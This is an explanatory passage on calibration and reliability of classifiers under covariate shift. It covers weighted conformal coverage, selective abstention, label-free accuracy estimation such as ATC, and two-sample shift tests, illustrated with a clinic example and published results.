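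Even the sharper bound can be too pessimistic when only a few inputs have large weights. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of the test population. Its weight is about 21, and everyone else's is about 0.99. Rejection sampling, an older approach that keeps each calibration example with probability w/B, would keep only about 5% of them. But E_train[w²] is 1.2, so the effective sample size is more than 80% of the original. Pournaderi proved that the chi-squared divergence sets a lower limit on the error for any way of choosing the threshold. Pournaderi also derived a third bound, which depends mainly on averages of the weights instead of the maximum.

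His November paper reports the surprising result that estimated weights can give more stable coverage than the true ones. Suppose that, by chance, 230 of the clinic's 1,000 calibration patients are old, rather than the expected 200. The true weights of 4 and 0.25 then give old patients 82.7% of the total weight, when they should have 80%. If the clinic calculates its weights from this same sample, they become 0.8/0.23 ≈ 3.48 and 0.2/0.77 ≈ 0.26, which corrects for the extra old patients and gives them exactly 80%.

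This benefit can arise when the calibration inputs help to determine the weights and the model for the ratio is correct. It does not correct a discriminator's errors on photographs. A developer who measures the uncertainty by bootstrapping (repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data) must also re-estimate the weights on every resample, because keeping them fixed gives the wrong uncertainty estimate.

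### Coverage is an average over inputs

Even correct weights guarantee coverage only on average over test inputs. Suppose an unweighted threshold covers 95% of young patients and 20% of old ones. In the training year, when 80% of patients are young, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80%. After the retirement village opens and only 20% are young, it falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 35%. Correct weights would restore the average to at least 80%, but possibly by covering every young patient and only 75% of the old ones, in which case an old patient could not rely on the 80% figure.

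The clinic can fix this by choosing a separate threshold for each age group, because it has many patients in each. Coverage within each group then holds however the age mix changes. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that when inputs vary continuously, a method can guarantee coverage at every input for all distributions only if its intervals have infinite expected length almost everywhere.

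## Abstaining and estimating accuracy from confidence

A prediction set that contains every label leaves the decision to a person. Many systems abstain in a simpler way, acting on a prediction if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise referring the case to someone. Developers also use confidence to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Covariate shift can make confidence unreliable for both purposes. Abstaining can still help when the confidences are miscalibrated, as long as correct predictions tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

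### Risk and coverage

A selective classifier can decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting these two values for every confidence threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better.

If a classifier is calibrated, a confidence threshold of 0.95 keeps the selective risk at or below 5%, but this may no longer hold after a shift. Suppose a classifier gives half of its predictions a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.7. On familiar data, 95% of the first half and 70% of the second are right. After a shift, the confidences stay the same, but only 80% and 40% are right. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier answers only the first half, and its selective risk rises from 5% to 20%. Abstaining still halves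 the error rate, which would be 40% if the classifier answered everything.

The clinic's two models show what calibration and ranking each contribute. With a threshold of 0.8, the age model answers only for young patients, and 10% of its answers are wrong. After the retirement village opens, this risk is still 10%, but coverage falls from 80% to 20%, so doctors have to see four times as many patients. The constant model gives every patient a confidence of 0.8, so it answers every case, and its risk rises from 20% to 50%. No threshold can reduce that risk, because the model doesn't rank any patient above another.

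Ortiz found a mild version of the age model's behaviour in Gemini 2.0 Flash. With up to 18 video frames per question, one confidence threshold gave an error rate of about 9% at 63.7% coverage. With six frames, the same threshold still gave about 9%, but coverage fell to 53.7%. Ortiz concludes that confidence responds too weakly to missing evidence for such thresholds to be reliable, although the threshold did keep the error rate steady on these 300 questions.

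### Recalibration and ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

For example, the ideal classifier with 80% accuracy makes no errors at coverage up to 80%, and is right 89% of the time at 90% coverage. Real classifiers do worse, partly because they rank inputs badly and partly because some labels are unpredictable.

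Recalibration that keeps the order of the confidences cannot reduce this shortfall, because the classifier still accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100 it improved ECE for all three network designs that Rabanser and Papernot tested but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Deep ensembles reduced the shortfall most, because averaging reorders the predictions.

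The shortfall grew as Rabanser and Papernot applied stronger corruption to CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. But lower accuracy would cause some of this growth even if the ranking were no worse. At any coverage below 60%, a classifier that ranked inputs at random would fall 10 points short of the ideal if its overall accuracy were 90%, and 40 points short if it were 60%.

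Scores other than confidence may rank shifted inputs better. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives scores from likelihood ratios and reports that, for two large pretrained image models, they gave the best risk–coverage trade-off of the methods compared. It also reports gains under covariate shift for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the gains don't depend on large-scale pretraining.

### Unknown bacteria and unfamiliar patients

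A threshold also has to work on inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria. On new sequences from the same classes, the classifiers were correct about 80% of the time. The researchers then mixed in sequences from 60 classes that were absent from training.

The deep ensemble had the best trade-off between accuracy and confidence, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But even the best method was right on less than 65% of its predictions with confidence 0.9 or more. Any prediction about an unknown class is wrong, so this result depends on how many unknown bacteria the test contained. If the best method was right on 90% of the known bacteria at that confidence level, more than a quarter of its confident predictions were about unknown ones. A laboratory that chose its confidence threshold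 using only known bacteria would not have anticipated these errors.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether doctors could use a model's uncertainty to identify patients unlike those in its training data. They use "covariate shift" for any change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) stays the same. Their models predicted death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, drawn from two American databases with 21,139 and 38,072 stays. They removed one group of patients from the training data, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and used AUROC to measure whether the models were more uncertain about the removed patients than about familiar ones.

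Only newborns, whose records differed most from the rest, stood out. For the other groups, none of the methods, including temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles, gave a reliable warning.

In another test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty machine or a typing error might. Most of the models became more confident as the error grew, and AUROC fell far below 0.5. This would be expected if their logits keep growing with distance from the training data, as Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Checking whether each measurement is within its allowed range would catch errors of this size more reliably than using the classifier's confidence.

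The patient groups are harder to interpret. Low uncertainty about an unfamiliar group is a problem only if predictions for that group are less accurate than the confidence implies. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tabular data, includes a test that moves from men to women in 1994 census records. Accuracy at predicting income rose by 9.5 percentage points, so a warning about the unfamiliar group would have been a false alarm.

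### Certified thresholds for language models

A developer with labelled calibration data can choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit without trusting the confidences. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, did this for small language models that choose among fixed options, limiting errors to 10% of answered questions. They tried thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive, calculated an upper bound on the error rate at each one with 90% confidence, and stopped at the first bound above 10%. With 100 answered calibration examples, a threshold passes if at most five answers are wrong.

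This guarantees with 90% probability that the limit holds, if the new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the limit failed. A certified threshold on the highest option probability failed to keep within the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, and a learned risk score certified the same way failed in 3 to 5. Even a valid 90% guarantee would allow nearly three failures in 27 tests on average, so the learned score did fairly well.

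The score combined signals such as entropy and the margin between the two most likely options. Its training data included two shifted datasets that were not used for testing. Saeed and colleagues deliberately excluded an input's distance from familiar data. This distance predicted errors for some shifts but not for others, because some unfamiliar questions were easy and the model gave confident wrong answers to some that looked familiar.

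### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

Deciding whether to keep using a classifier requires an estimate of its overall accuracy. If the classifier is calibrated on the test distribution, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so you can estimate accuracy without labeled test data. If it is overconfident by 20 points on average, the estimate is 20 points too high. After the retirement village opens, the age model's average confidence is 66%, which matches its accuracy, but the constant model's is 80%, even though it is right half the time.

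One adjustment starts from the accuracy on familiar data and subtracts the drop in confidence:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

This method, called difference of confidences, corrects for any gap between the classifier's average confidence and its accuracy before the shift. It assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence, which is often untrue. When Su and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on new varieties of familiar objects, its accuracy was 60.7%, but the estimate would have been 82.3% from average confidence and 79.9% from difference of confidences.

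### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose counting confident predictions instead of averaging their confidences. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts with labelled held-out data from the training distribution. Suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten such examples and its confidences are

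0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.65

The developer looks for a threshold that the same share of examples exceeds. Eight of the ten confidences are above 0.85, so 0.85 will do. It doesn't matter which eight predictions were right. The developer then runs the classifier on unlabelled test inputs. Suppose the new confidences are

0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.87, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78, 0.70, 0.60

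Five of the ten are above 0.85, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. Average confidence would give 84%, and difference of confidences would give 73%. ATC's estimate falls further here because many predictions lie close to the threshold, so a small drop in confidence moves them below it.

Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy instead of confidence as the score, and the ATC results in the table use it. The table shows how far several estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. The disagreement method trains two networks and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which they disagree.

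| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living17, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living17, new varieties | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but it was still off by 11 points for new varieties of animal and by 18 points for new varieties of inanimate object in another dataset.

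ATC can also fail where average confidence succeeds. In training, the age model is right 84% of the time, with confidence 0.9 on 80% of its predictions and 0.6 on the rest. The threshold that comes closest to matching this accuracy lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and 80% of predictions exceed it. After the retirement village opens, only 20% exceed it, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 20% when the true figure is 66%. ATC in effect counts every prediction for an old patient as an error, although about 60% of them are right. It seems to work on photographs because the number of predictions below the threshold tends to change by about as much as the number of errors, but this is not guaranteed.

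The gains were smaller in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025). Moreo trained language models on reviews from one source to recognise positive ones, then tested them on mixtures of reviews from the old and new sources. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 5.0 points over 18 combinations of model and sources. ATC reduced this to 3.8, and difference of confidences with a learned correction reduced it to 3.7. ATC helped most when the shift was large. It cut the error from 11.3 points to 2.6 for one model trained on business reviews and tested on film reviews, but raised it from 2.5 points to 5.4 for the same kind of model moved between two sources of film reviews.

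Moreo also proved that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on the test distribution would yield a perfect estimate of its accuracy, and vice versa. Estimating accuracy without labels therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of calibration.

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that performance estimates based only on a classifier's own outputs inherit its biases, and that shift amplifies those biases. They combine the classifier's predictions with those of a foundation model and measure how closely the classifier agrees with the combined predictions. They report substantial improvements across many datasets, but a mistake that both models share would still count as agreement.

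### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Suppose a developer knows exactly the training distribution and the distribution of inputs at test time. The developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if these facts, together with the assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible p(y|x) for the test data. If two remain possible, some classifier would be more accurate under one than the other, and the unlabelled data would look the same in both cases.

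In the clinic, covariate shift and label shift can both explain why 35% of this year's patients are old. Under covariate shift the age model is still right about 60% of old patients and 90% of young ones, so its accuracy is

0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.795

Under label shift the risks have risen to about 0.86 and 0.31, and its accuracy is

0.35 × 0.86 + 0.65 × 0.69 ≈ 0.75

The model's confidences are the same in both cases, but its accuracy is 79.5% under covariate shift and 75% under label shift, so no method that estimates accuracy from those confidences alone can be right in both. The difference is small here, but if p(y|x) can change without restriction, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

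If the covariate shift assumption holds and the training data cover the test inputs, test accuracy equals the share of correct predictions on old labelled data, with each example weighted by the density ratio. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume an unchanged p(y|x). It studies cases where a population change coincides with data quality problems, which can break that assumption.

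### Tests that detect a change in inputs

A more modest goal is to detect that the inputs have changed and then investigate. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the probability that a classifier gives to one class. At each value, it compares the share of old inputs below that value with the share of new inputs below it. The test statistic is the largest difference. If 30% of old inputs and 50% of new ones fall below 0.8, and the difference is smaller everywhere else, the statistic is 0.2. The test indicates a change if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

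This does not work well directly on photographs because they have too many pixels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore compared ways of summarising each image first. The best method used the classifier's softmax probabilities and ran one test per class. Running many tests increases the chance of a false alarm, so with ten classes, each test has to use a 0.5% significance level to keep the overall chance within 5%. The table compares the share of simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 detected by these tests, by tests on raw pixels, and by a discriminator trained to tell old images from new ones.

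| Number of new images | Raw pixels | Softmax probabilities | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Detection depended heavily on the kind of shift. With 10,000 images, the softmax tests always detected strong noise but detected slight noise only 10% of the time. When the researchers removed some of the images of one class, the tests detected the change in only 7% of cases with 100 images. Saeed and colleagues tested how often their language models predicted each label, and this test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequencies that tests on confidence and on internal features missed.

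### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

A shift can be detectable without reducing accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles covering half a circle and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their tests detected the shift, but accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, which made no practical difference. With enough data, a test can detect any difference in what it measures, however small, so a tiny p-value does not mean that a shift is large or harmful.

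A test can also miss a harmful change. The constant model still outputs 0.2 for every patient after the retirement village opens, so a test on its outputs would miss the fall in accuracy. A test on the patients' ages would detect this shift, but not the effect of the vaccine, which left the ages unchanged. Conversely, a test on the age model's outputs would raise an alarm when more old patients arrived, although the model's confidence would remain calibrated.

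Several recent works criticise tests that respond to any change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting degraded medical systems, finds that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods for raising false alarms on harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead presents a method that raises an alarm only if the running error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

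Without labels, such monitors need a substitute for the true error rate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Garg and colleagues' argument also applies to the second model, because its estimates can become wrong when p(y|x) changes.

Labelling a few of the new inputs removes much of the doubt about a classifier's accuracy on them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a discriminator most confidently identifies as new and checking the classifier on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. However, accuracy on these inputs may be lower than on the new data as a whole, because they are the most unusual. A random sample avoids this bias. If a classifier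 is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 100 labelled inputs estimates its accuracy with a standard error of 4 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.
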